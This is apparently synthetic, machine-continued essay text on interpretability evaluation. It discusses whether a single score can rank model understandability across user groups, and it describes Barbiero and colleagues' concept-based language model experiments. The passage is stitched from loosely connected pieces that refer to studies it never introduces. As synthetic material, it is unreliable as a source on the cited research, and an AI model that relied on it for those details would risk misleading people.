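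Whether one measure can serve many users depends on how different groups rank the same models. If officers, applicants and auditors all found the same models hardest, a single score could rank models for everyone, even if officers made fewer mistakes overall. So the fact that experts did better than students in the study of animal trees does not by itself show that the two groups need different measures. If groups often disagreed about which of two models was harder, that would be a reason to use surveys or personalised measures.

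The crucial test of the translation proposal is to compare models that an algorithm optimised for the fitted score with equally accurate models optimised for size. If new users understood the first group better, the survey would have given the algorithm useful information about them, but if they only preferred those models, the information would have been about their tastes.

Barbiero and colleagues accept part of this standard. They hold that once someone has fixed the assumptions about a user, researchers can check a model against those assumptions without a user study. But they say that user studies could refute the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. In their experiments on language models, they measured how well the models predicted text, how well the models' concepts matched annotations, and how much changing a concept affected the output. They report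 that their model performed as well as comparable opaque ones, which is evidence that the requirements need not make a model less accurate. They would have to test the model on readers to find out whether the requirements also make it easier to understand.
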